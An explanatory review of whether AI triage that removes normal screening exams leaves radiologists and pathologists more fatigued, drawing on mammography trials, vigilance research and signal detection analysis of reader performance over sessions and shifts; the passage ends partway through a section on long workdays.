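# Reader fatigue and time per case when AI leaves only the difficult exams to radiologists and pathologists

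## Why might removing easy exams tire readers instead of relieving them?

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and pathologists interpret tissue and cells on slides. Many of these exams are normal, especially in screening of people without symptoms. AI systems can now identify many of the exams that are almost certainly normal. Filtering means using such a system to remove those exams from the list a human reads. The reader, who may be a radiologist, pathologist, trained radiographer or cytotechnologist (a laboratory specialist in cell samples), then has a shorter list with a larger share of difficult cases. Hospitals short of specialists hope this will save time and attention, but some specialists suspect it will wear them out. Few studies have measured fatigue on filtered lists, so most of the argument rests on inference and on studies of ordinary lists and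 laboratory test sets.

In the German PRAIM study, published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software labelled 56.7% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) normal. Radiologists still read every exam, spending a mean of 39 seconds on those labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest. At those speeds, 100 mammograms would take a reader about 85 minutes. Removing the 57 labelled normal would leave 43 exams, which would take 48 minutes. The reader would have 57% fewer exams but only 44% less reading time, and the average time per exam would rise from 51 to 67 seconds.

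These times come from ordinary lists, and the radiologists could see the label, which may itself have made them read faster. The remaining exams are also harder only relative to the ones removed. Roughly one in 100 women screened has breast cancer, so even on the filtered list about 42 of the 43 are healthy.

### Three workflows

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each exam and disagreements go to a third reader or a discussion. Programmes can add AI to this process in three ways, which leave human readers with quite different lists of exams.

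In one workflow, AI replaces one of the two readers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated the effect for Norway, and the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, summarised in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, tested the idea on real screening exams. Each human reader sees the same mix of easy and difficult exams as before but reads fewer lists. People must still settle the doubtful cases on which the AI and the human reader disagree. Across the studies compared in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the number of exams going to arbitration after such a replacement ranged from 21% lower to 305% higher.

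A second workflow sends low-risk exams to one reader instead of two, so a human still looks at every exam. Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, whose latest results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used this workflow. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, exams at low or intermediate risk got a single reading and high-risk exams got two. The effect on readers depends on how a clinic divides the work. A reader who does all the first readings has an ordinary list, while one who does only second readings has an enriched list, meaning one with a higher prevalence (share of diseased cases) than ordinary practice. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled a similar workflow in which AI acts as the second reader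 for some exams.

In the third workflow, AI clears exams that no human then sees. The AITIC trial (abstract on cancer.fr) tested this strategy on 31,301 women. Exams that the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two readers with AI support judged the rest. Standard double reading ran alongside for comparison. One product already has European approval to report chest X-rays without abnormalities by itself, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). This is unlawful in Britain, where radiation rules still require a human to sign off each report.

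The German reading times make the difference visible. The table assumes 100 exams, 57 of them low-risk, with one cancer among the other 43.

| Workflow | Human readings | Share of readings spent on the other 43 exams | Cancers per 100 readings | Mean seconds per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 200 | 43% | 1.0 | 51 |
| AI replaces one reader | 100 | 43% | 1.0 | 51 |
| Low-risk exams get one reader | 143 | 60% | 1.4 | 56 |
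| Low-risk exams get no reader | 86 | 100% | 2.3 | 67 |

Fatigue is therefore a concern mostly in the last row, somewhat in the row above it, and hardly at all when AI replaces a reader. Trials often report all of these as "workload reduction", which hides the distinction.

### Relief or intensification

Over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal exams. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a 2025 analysis, cites studies in which AI could identify up to 50% of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays as needing no human review. The hopeful prediction is that removing these exams would make the work less monotonous and leave more time for each remaining exam. Nash and colleagues make this case for chest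 X-rays, arguing that radiologists could spend more of their time on subtle or complex abnormalities.

The same article also contains the opposite prediction, that radiologists left with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle findings may face "increasing diagnostic load, fatigue, and risk of error". The reasoning is that quick normal exams give radiologists a rest between demanding ones, and filtering removes that rest. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, add that a steady supply of normal exams lets radiologists recalibrate and keep normal anatomy in mind. They suspect that a day of only highly complex studies, such as scans of brain tumours after surgery, may cause stress.

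Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) wrote in *Fatigue in radiology* that if AI sifted out the straightforward normal cases, the remaining cases would be more difficult, "which may increase fatigue but also increase prevalence and therefore sensitivity". Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags. Readers tend to flag more of these cases when disease is more common on the list, so they could be more tired and still catch more disease.

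These are all predictions. None of these articles measured readers working from a list with the easy exams removed, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton present their claim as a postulate.

Psychological theories disagree about whether removing easy exams should help or hurt readers. They try to explain the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare targets as time on task grows (time on task is how long, or for how many cases, a person has worked since the last break). *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews these theories. Underload theories hold that monotonous work bores people and their minds wander, so filtering should help. Overload theories hold that sustained, difficult discrimination exhausts a limited mental capacity, so filtering should hurt. Some researchers combine the two in a single curve, with performance best at moderate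 cognitive load (the mental effort that a case or a session demands). One experiment found a marked decline at low and high load and none in between, but the result does not always replicate, and it comes from computer tasks with no patients. If the curve is real, the effect of filtering depends on the reader's current load. A reader drowsing through a screening list has room for more load before performance suffers, but one who already reads complicated scans may not.

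If the filtered list stays short, the reader faces the same 43 demanding mammograms as before, but without the 57 easy ones in between. The intensification argument holds in this case only if the easy exams were restful. It isn't obvious that they were, because a reader doesn't know in advance that a mammogram is clear and still has to search it and decide.

The argument gets much stronger if the department refills the list with demanding exams. At 67 seconds each, 76 of them fit into the old 85 minutes, in which the reader used to see 43. Many departments seem likely to refill the list this way. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited over 30 days for a report. A hospital in that position will probably not let the reader rest for the saved half hour.

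The effect also depends on how many normal exams the software removes. In the chest X-ray studies that Nash and colleagues cite, systems tuned to catch over 99% of abnormal exams recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Radiologists would still read the remaining 33% to 72%, including some of the easy exams that give them a break.

### Kinds of fatigue, and how researchers measure them

"Fatigue" covers several states with different causes, and removing easy exams may not change them all in the same direction. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021), a review mainly about drivers, distinguishes fatigue caused by the task from fatigue caused by lack of sleep.

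Sleep-related fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake and on the body clock. Task-related fatigue can be passive, caused by monotony, or active, caused by long stretches of high mental load. In passive fatigue, arousal drifts from its best level and attention wanders as a repetitive task becomes less rewarding. Chong and Baldwin doubt the popular idea that mental effort drains the brain's energy supply, since the brain's energy use barely differs between effort and rest. They propose that heavily used connections between nerve cells build up a load that only sleep clears, until small regions of the brain briefly go silent, as if asleep, while the person is awake.

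Readers also get visual fatigue, the strain of focusing and aligning their eyes on a nearby screen for hours. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a 2016 review, distinguishes this from decision fatigue, in which people who have made many judgements in a row start taking mental shortcuts without noticing.

Filtering out easy exams should reduce passive fatigue, but it could raise active fatigue if demanding cases follow one another without a gap. It should not affect sleep-related fatigue unless it changes working hours. Visual fatigue could rise or fall, because readers would spend less time at the screen but search more closely. Lessons from automated driving apply poorly here, because driver-assistance systems take over the active work and leave the human with monotonous monitoring, while filtering does roughly the reverse.

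Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure fatigue. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale measures how sleepy a person is at that moment, and the Swedish Occupational Fatigue Inventory has separate scales for different aspects of fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton note that much of the literature treats fatigue and sleepiness as the same thing, which makes it harder to tell whether a list was too dull or too hard.

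Other researchers measure changes in the eyes. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 bone exams before and after a day of clinical work. Afterward, their eyes were less accurate at accommodation (adjusting focus between near and far), they felt more tired, and their diagnostic accuracy was at least 4% lower. The review reports similar results for 44 readers of chest CT scans, using dark vergence, the angle at which the two eyes come to rest in darkness, as the eye measure. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, however, report that in the CT experiment neither general nor visual fatigue was consistently higher after work, and that accuracy fell only among the trainees. Both experiments used laboratory test sets.

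A camera can record blinks without interrupting the reading. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 23 readers through 40 cases of tomosynthesis, a breast X-ray technique that produces a stack of thin slices instead of a few flat views. The average blink lengthened by 0.38 milliseconds with each case, but accuracy did not change.

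*Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 readers who had a break during a similar 40-case session with 24 who did not. Those without a break reported more fatigue (44% against 33% on the rating scale) and blinked for longer (296 against 286 milliseconds). Both groups were right 87% of the time. The comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers dropped the break partway through the project, so the two groups came largely from different hospitals.

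There is also reason for some doubt about the blink figures. The two studies share several researchers and use nearly the same task, yet one puts the average blink at the start of the session at about 49 milliseconds and the other at about 285, presumably because the detection software differed. A hospital could not yet use a blink length from either study as a warning level.

Because these signs are indirect, many researchers instead track accuracy over a session or a working day and treat a decline as fatigue. Accuracy is what patients care about, but it can change for reasons other than tiredness.

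### Sensitivity, specificity and the decision threshold

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. A reader recalls 80 of those 100 for further tests, along with 396 of the 9,900 healthy women. The reader's sensitivity is 80%, and the specificity, the share of healthy women the reader clears, is 96%.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the screening of 1,069,566 women in England. Double reading caught 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, so screening caught 81% of the total. Individual readers' specificity ranged from about 95% to 97%.

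Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, treats every exam as producing some amount of suspicion in the reader. Exams with cancer produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The decision threshold is the amount of suspicion that a reader needs before flagging a case. How far apart the two groups lie is a separate quantity, the reader's ability to tell diseased from healthy, which researchers write as d′:

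d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the reader above, d′ is 0.84 + 1.75, or about 2.6. The next table shows what happens when the threshold or d′ changes.

| Reader | Cancers flagged (of 100) | Healthy women flagged (of 9,900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 396 | 80% | 96% | 2.6 |
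| Stricter threshold | 76 | 297 | 76% | 97% | 2.6 |
| Weaker discrimination | 76 | 396 | 76% | 96% | 2.5 |
| Weaker discrimination, looser threshold | 79 | 495 | 79% | 95% | 2.5 |

The reader with the stricter threshold and the one with weaker discrimination both miss four more cancers than at the start. The stricter reader also recalls 99 fewer healthy women, while the other reader's misses bring no offsetting benefit. If a study reports only sensitivity, the two readers look the same. The remedies differ because rest might restore discrimination, whereas a drifting threshold may call for feedback or a different mix of cases. The two problems are often confused. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work suggesting that much of the vigilance decrement in laboratories is a shift towards a stricter threshold.

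The bottom row illustrates the 2019 prediction. Fatigue has weakened the reader's ability to tell abnormal cases from normal ones, but higher prevalence has made the reader more willing to flag an exam. Sensitivity therefore returns nearly to its starting level, but with 99 more false alarms.

Filtering can also lower a reader's measured specificity even when the reader's decisions stay the same. Suppose the software clears 5,700 of the healthy women, all of whom this reader would have cleared too. The reader makes the same decisions as before on the other 4,300, flagging 80 of the 100 cancers and 396 of the 4,200 healthy women. Specificity drops from 96% to 91% on the filtered list. A fair comparison has to count every woman screened, including those whose exams only the software handled.

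So few studies have tied a fatigue measure to missed disease because cancers are rare in screening. A reader in English screening interprets at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At one cancer per 100 women, that makes about 50 cancers, of which a reader with 80% sensitivity misses ten. If fatigue cut sensitivity to 76%, the reader would miss two more a year, and some of the misses would come to light only years later. An eye-tracking study of a few dozen readers could not detect that difference in ordinary practice.

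Researchers therefore use test sets enriched with cancers. Partridge and colleagues used 40 cases, of which 19 were cancers, so one extra miss lowers a reader's sensitivity by about five percentage points. Among readers who took no break, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first half of the session to 90% in the second, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Taylor-Phillips and Stinton add that readers behave differently with enriched test sets than they do in the clinic. Screening databases contain a million women's results and the time of every decision, but no record of how tired the readers were. The 2019 review recommends large studies that take several simple fatigue measures from the same radiologists and relate them to real error rates.

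## Do readers get worse as a reading session goes on?

The belief that people miss more the longer they search dates from the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They missed more blips as the hours passed, despite their training and an obvious motive to stay alert. In a 1944 report, the Royal Air Force said that detection dropped about 30 minutes into a watch for submarines and 45 minutes into a watch for aircraft.

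The air force turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He had observers spend two hours watching a clock hand that moved in small steps and reporting the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists have since reproduced this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many laboratory tasks. Detection usually stops falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop comes in the first 15.

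Regulators applied the idea to workplaces. European aviation rules give baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and British cervical screening guidance also limited continuous reading. According to the 2006 European breast screening guidelines, performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes, or at most about 120 mammograms in a row. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, point out that such advice rests mainly on expert opinion.

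Laboratory studies do not clearly predict how a list of harder cases would affect readers over a session. Detection declines more over time when events come quickly, when the target is faint, or when people have to compare what they see with something they remember. But results for complex tasks are mixed. In one experiment, the detection of observers monitoring three displays at once declined from the first signal. In others, observers monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with hardly any decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

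Evidence from real work is scarce. For their 2024 analysis of English screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, only four of them in real working conditions. One was the wartime radar report. Another followed 16 radar operators monitoring live air traffic with simulated targets mixed in, and their detection did not decline. In the third, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated weapons as colleagues on the usual 20-minute turns, though a decline appeared when bags came through at a high rate. The fourth was the Norwegian mammography study by Backmann and colleagues.

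### Reading the same batch from opposite ends

English breast screening was a good place to test the idea because the two readers in double reading normally go through each batch in the same order. If attention fades, women near the start of a batch get two fresh readers and women near the end get two tired ones. Reversing the order for one reader would give each of these women one fresh reader. That reader should flag some cancers that the tired one misses, so the two would disagree more often, and arbitration would turn some of those disagreements into extra diagnoses.

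Earlier records gave some reason to expect reading to change during a session. *The time course of cancer detection performance* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) found that recall rates declined during a session, in ordinary screening and in an enriched test set. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) then examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre. After a break of an hour or more, recall was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases than in the next ten. Seven readers were too few to show whether they also found more cancers in the first ten.

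The randomised trial that followed was called CO-OPS. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), gave each batch an equal chance of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, or either one backwards alone. Including batches that both read backwards kept the readers blind, because someone reading in reverse could not tell whether the other reader was doing the same.

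*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of the trial, which included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Screening detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Rates of recall (4.14% against 4.17%) and disagreement between readers (3.43% against 3.48%) also barely differed.

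The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which older records from eight centres had suggested. The result was null, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.02 points to a gain of 0.04, which excludes a benefit of that size. There was also no benefit among the first and last five cases of each batch, where the reversal should have mattered most, or in batches that both readers took later in the working day.

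About 13% of women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as intended, mostly because readers had changed the order. At 30 of the centres, the second reader's software did not hide the first reader's decision. But the 16 centres where it was hidden had the same detection rates for the two groups as the trial overall, 0.88% and 0.87%.

A reader's decisions did change within a batch, though. Individual readers wanted to recall 6.4% of women in the first position and 4.6% in the fortieth, while their odds of detecting a cancer stayed practically the same. This drift did not show up in the comparison between the groups, even though two readers starting at the same end would both be most willing to recall the same women. The researchers suggest that the extra recalls at the start fell on different women, because readers differ in the kinds of abnormality that worry them.

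The trial left a large gap in the evidence on whether readers get worse during a session. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so many batches ended at about the point where the decline in performance seen in laboratory studies would be nearly complete. Many readers also went straight from one batch to the next, so position in a batch was a poor measure of how long they had been reading.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

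For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to join consecutive batches into continuous sessions. A session ended when the reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. With three years of follow-up, they could estimate sensitivity as well as the number of cancers found. The same 360 readers had worked from ordinary screening lists, with no AI filtering.

The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection or sensitivity as readers worked through 200 women's mammograms. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the fortieth woman, 3.69% at the hundredth and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. These modelled rates adjust for age and earlier attendance and leave out the first case of each session, which is probably why they are lower than the trial's raw figures. In a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between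 the highest and lowest rates is 28,400 recalls a year.

Readers also sped up, from a mean of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start to 64.4 by the twentieth case and 55.1 by the two-hundredth. Half of the speed-up came in the first 20 cases. The median over all cases was 36 seconds, lower than the mean because a minority of cases were slow. At the median speed, 200 cases take two hours, four times as long as the watch Mackworth recommended.

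Readers recalled a larger share of cases just after a break than later in a session, which a simple fatigue theory would not predict. After at least eight hours away from reading, their recall rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the two-hundredth case. When the analysis counted every break of 20 minutes or more, the rate started at 4.7% and ended at 3.2%. Rested readers thus raised more false alarms, and a short break only partly restored the higher recall rate seen after a long one.

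#### Could the women or the readers explain the pattern?

Mammograms appear in a session in the order of the women's appointments, not at random, and women with early appointments may differ from those who come later. The programme recalled 7.8% of first-time attenders but only 3.2% of women who had attended before. If more first-time attenders came early in the day, the recall rate would fall during the session even if the reader's performance stayed the same.

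Recall and reading time fell whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, with over half a million women in each group. Readers going backwards saw the late appointments first, so if the women's characteristics had caused the decline, recall would have risen through the batch. Differences between early and late appointments are therefore a very unlikely explanation.

Readers also choose how long to work. If those who read 200 cases in a row are faster and recall less often than others, they would account for more of the decisions late in a session, and average recall and reading time would fall even if no individual reader changed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length, and recall and reading time still declined.

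This check cannot remove every effect of readers choosing when to stop. A reader who feels tired at case 80 can stop, so the long sessions are likely to be the ones in which the reader felt able to continue. The results support letting readers make that choice, but they are much weaker evidence about a reader who has to finish a long list even when tired.

Cancer detection may have stayed flat, but the data are also compatible with a decline after 200 women in which readers miss one in twelve of the cancers they would have caught at the start. The odds ratio for detecting cancer was 0.998 for each five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to odds about 8% lower, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher.

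#### Why a mammogram differs from a radar screen

A mammogram stays on the screen, so a reader whose attention lapses can look again, whereas an observer who missed the brief double jump in Mackworth's test could not. Readers can also spend three minutes on one woman's mammogram and 20 seconds on the next. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this control over timing is one reason they saw no decrement. Control over breaks may be another, since most laboratory experiments find that breaks reduce the decrement, and the baggage screeners who chose when to stop reported feeling more engaged.

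They also point to motivation, since a reader who misses a cancer may have harmed someone, while a volunteer who misses a double jump suffers no consequences. Motivation is harder to accept as the main explanation, because the wartime aircrews had plenty of it and still missed submarines.

### The Norwegian batches

The Norwegian study has more readings but a weaker design. Backmann and colleagues analysed 2,937,312 readings of mammograms from 610,104 women by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. A batch ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 to 5, and if either gave a score of 2 or more, the exam went to a discussion about recall.

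In the raw results, radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch and only 3.8 after position 66. But some suspicious exams were read first because, when waiting times were long, radiographers or the first reader had alerted the next reader to them. Exams read on their own had a cancer rate of nearly 48 per 1,000, which is very unlikely to be chance. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three positions out of their main models, which also adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

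A much smaller decline remained. The table gives the modelled results, with d′ (the ability to tell diseased from healthy) calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Position in batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.4% | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 4.9% | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 |
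| 150 | 3.7 | 4.3% | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 3.9% | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 3.3% | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 |

Per 10,000 readings, a radiologist would flag four fewer cancers and raise 150 fewer false alarms at position 200 than at position 10. The other reader would catch some of those four cancers. A false alarm here also has milder consequences than in England, because it leads first to a discussion between colleagues.

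The sensitivity figures are too high in absolute terms because Backmann and colleagues had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds. They counted a missed cancer only if the other radiologist had flagged it. The early reading of suspicious exams could also have distorted the trend beyond position 3. If colleagues passed on the conspicuous cancers to be read first, the ones left for later would be subtler, and sensitivity would drop even if the radiologist's performance stayed the same. The Norwegian data had no reversed batches that could be used to test for this.

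Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 exams, balancing fewer false alarms against missed cancers. Their table shows no sudden drop at that point or anywhere else. The choice depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find another cancer.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

In the Norwegian table, sensitivity falls by about six points between positions 10 and 300, but d′ hardly changes. If d′ had stayed at exactly 2.83 while specificity rose as it did, sensitivity would still have fallen by five points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from a stricter decision threshold. The radiologists seem about as able to tell cancer from healthy tissue late in a batch as they were early on.

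Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer a similar explanation for England, using the multiple-decision model of search. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed this model to explain why people miss rare targets. In it, the reader picks out a suspicious region, compares it with a decision threshold and either flags it or moves on to another. The search ends when the reader flags a region or reaches a *quitting threshold*, the point at which looking further no longer seems worthwhile. Long runs without a target change both thresholds, so the reader demands more evidence before flagging a region and gives up sooner.

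The multiple-decision model predicts that as a session goes on, readers will speed up, recall fewer women and keep roughly the same d′. All three happened in England, and there are signs of the same drift elsewhere. Backmann and colleagues recount that ten Dutch radiologists in *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography* (2020) gave lower suspicion scores and read faster as a batch went on. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports that in tomosynthesis, recall and reading time improved during a batch with no change in sensitivity. The researchers credited perceptual adaptation, so the multiple-decision model is not the only proposed explanation.

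In Norway, the median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150, but Backmann and colleagues estimated that reading time accounted for only 17% of the fall in flagged cancers. Experts may lose little by cutting a search short, because they can often sense within a quarter of a second that a mammogram is abnormal and then look in the right places first.

What sets the quitting threshold in real screening is less clear. A screening reader may not find out about a missed cancer for years, yet many models assume that people learn from their misses and search longer next time. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) propose that without such feedback, people judge how long to search by how long they took to find earlier targets. Their experiments, on ordinary visual search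 tasks, supported this. If it holds for mammograms, a reader who has recently found only obvious cancers might stop searching too early to find a subtle one.

A stricter threshold for recalling women normally means missing more cancers, but English readers appeared to become stricter without doing so. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that these readers recall so readily at the start of a session that the women they later stop recalling have only minimal signs and almost never have cancer. They argue that Norwegian radiologists may be working at a threshold where becoming stricter misses more cancers. Differences in the women screened and in the time between screening rounds complicate the comparison, since English screening found about twice as many cancers per 1,000 women.

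A simpler possibility is that readers in the two countries drifted in much the same way, and the English data were too imprecise to establish the small loss of cancers that came with it. If an English reader starts with 80% sensitivity, and recall falls from 4.66% to 3.24% while d′ stays constant, sensitivity would drop to about 74% on the usual bell-curve assumptions, so the reader would detect 8% fewer cancers. That matches the central estimate from the English odds ratio and is close to Norway's 10% fall between positions 10 and 200. The Norwegian radiologists were also not obviously stricter to begin with, as they flagged almost 6% of women early in a batch.

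On either interpretation, mandatory breaks, the usual remedy for fatigue, are poorly suited to the problem. After a break, readers would go back to recalling women more readily, which would catch at most a few more cancers and recall many more healthy women. A department that wanted to catch those extra cancers could ask readers to recall more readily all the time.

### Larger declines in the laboratory

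Laboratory sessions have produced bigger changes. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014), Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six experiments in which radiologists and other qualified readers worked through enriched test sets. They pooled two of the mammography experiments, leaving five datasets. The table shows the modelled change in percentage points from the beginning to the end of a session. An asterisk marks changes for which chance is an unlikely explanation (p below 0.05).

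| Test set | Cases per session | Share abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, lung nodules | 100 | 50% | −41* | +3 | −9% |
| Chest X-rays, lung nodules | 100 | 50% | −8* | +5 | no data |
| Bone X-rays, fractures | 60 | 50% | −1 | +27* | −18% |
| Mammograms, pooled | 50 | 76% | −7 | +7 | −23% |
| Mammograms | 27 | 41% | +15* | +8* | −16% |

Readers sped up in all four datasets with timings. In the three longest sessions they also became less inclined to call a case abnormal. The two mammography sets showed no clear shift, and in the shortest sessions both sensitivity and specificity improved. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues wonder whether readers warm up over the first few dozen cases, level off and then decline. That would fit the table, but the long and short sessions also used different kinds of images, so session length may not be the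 cause.

Eye tracking in the pooled mammography experiments showed that readers looked at a suspicious location for 0.6 seconds less by the end of a session than at the beginning, when a typical look lasted around two seconds. They took as long as before to reach the abnormality, so they were apparently still finding the right spots but spending less time deciding about them.

The CT result differs from the others because readers missed far more nodules by the end of the session but gained almost no specificity. A change of threshold alone would have raised specificity more, so they probably lost some ability to discriminate. They gave the lowest possible score to 10% of the scans with nodules in the first quarter of the session and to 41% in the last. This experiment also gave readers the least freedom, because the software scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed and a reader whose attention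 lapsed could not take longer. It is closer to Mackworth's clock than anything in the English or Norwegian data, and its result is the closest to a true vigilance decrement.

The remaining results need more caution. None of the experiments was designed to answer this question. The researchers chose them because the raw data were available to them, and they did not correct for testing many effects at once. In the fracture experiment, readers saw 30 easier cases and then 30 harder ones. The model adjusted for difficulty, but because the harder cases came second, it is hard to know how much of the 27-point change was due to time on task.

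The drift in these test sets is hard to explain by rare disease alone, because half of the X-rays and CT scans were abnormal. Readers who learned this as they went along should have become more willing to flag a case, but they became less willing. Perhaps they had expected an even higher share of abnormal cases in an experiment. If not, there was another cause, such as fatigue or growing familiarity with the task, and a list with more abnormal cases would not necessarily prevent the drift.

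In the tomosynthesis sessions studied by Chen and colleagues and by Partridge and colleagues, readers' blinks grew longer but their accuracy did not fall significantly. So readers can evidently tire without reading worse, at least over two hours.

### Which of these does a filtered list resemble?

None of these researchers followed readers through a filtered list. The English and Norwegian results come from ordinary screening, and the rest come from enriched test sets in a laboratory. For breast screening, a filtered list is closer to ordinary practice than to a test set in most respects. In the German example, about 2.3% of the remaining mammograms come from women with cancer, compared with roughly 1% on an ordinary list. In the test sets, 41% or more of the cases were abnormal. As in ordinary practice, the reader of a filtered list still controls the pace, and real patients depend on the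 result.

Filtering does, however, leave a higher share of healthy cases that look suspicious, which makes the list more like the test sets researchers often use in the laboratory. The English data cannot show how readers would perform over 200 such cases in a row. Laboratory findings on vigilance suggest that fewer exams per minute and more frequent cancers should reduce the decline in performance over a session, while fainter differences between diseased and healthy tissue should increase it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments in which people rested briefly between events that came at predictable intervals and did worse once the timing became irregular. This lends some support to the idea that easy exams work as short rests, although radiologists who set their own pace can pause without them.

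For other kinds of imaging, the share of abnormal exams could be much closer to that in the test sets. Suppose half of a hospital's chest X-rays are abnormal and the software removes 60% of the normal ones. Of every 100 exams, 50 abnormal and 20 normal ones remain, so 71% of the new list is abnormal. If a department also sets quotas that push readers to keep a fixed speed, it removes the freedom to vary their pace that may have protected the English readers.

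Shorter lists could themselves raise recall rates. Almost half of the fall in English recall over 200 cases happened in the first 40. A reader who used to read 100 mammograms and now stops after 43 would do nearly all of the reading in that early phase, when readers recall more readily. If the fall depends on the number of cases read, recall per exam would rise even if the exams were no harder. If it depends on minutes spent reading, the rise would be smaller, because 43 slow exams take more than half as long as the original 100. Cases and minutes rise together on ordinary lists, so their effects are hard to separate in the existing studies.

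## Do late hours, long shifts and heavy volume lower accuracy?

Breast screening readers can usually stop when they feel tired, but a radiologist covering a hospital overnight has to read the next trauma scan even if it arrives ten hours into a shift. Filtering would give that radiologist fewer exams without necessarily changing the hours, so it matters whether errors come from the hours worked or the number of exams. The evidence comes from laboratory test sets and from ordinary hospital and screening lists, not from filtered lists.

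### Before and after a day's work

The bone X-ray experiment described earlier comes from *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010). Half of its 40 readers were residents (radiologists in training) and half were attendings (fully trained radiologists). The working day between their two sessions averaged about eight hours, according to HealthLeaders.

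Krupinski and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen exam with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen exam without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The readers averaged 0.885 before work and 0.852 after. Out of 1,000 such pairs, they would put 115 in the wrong order before work and 148 after.

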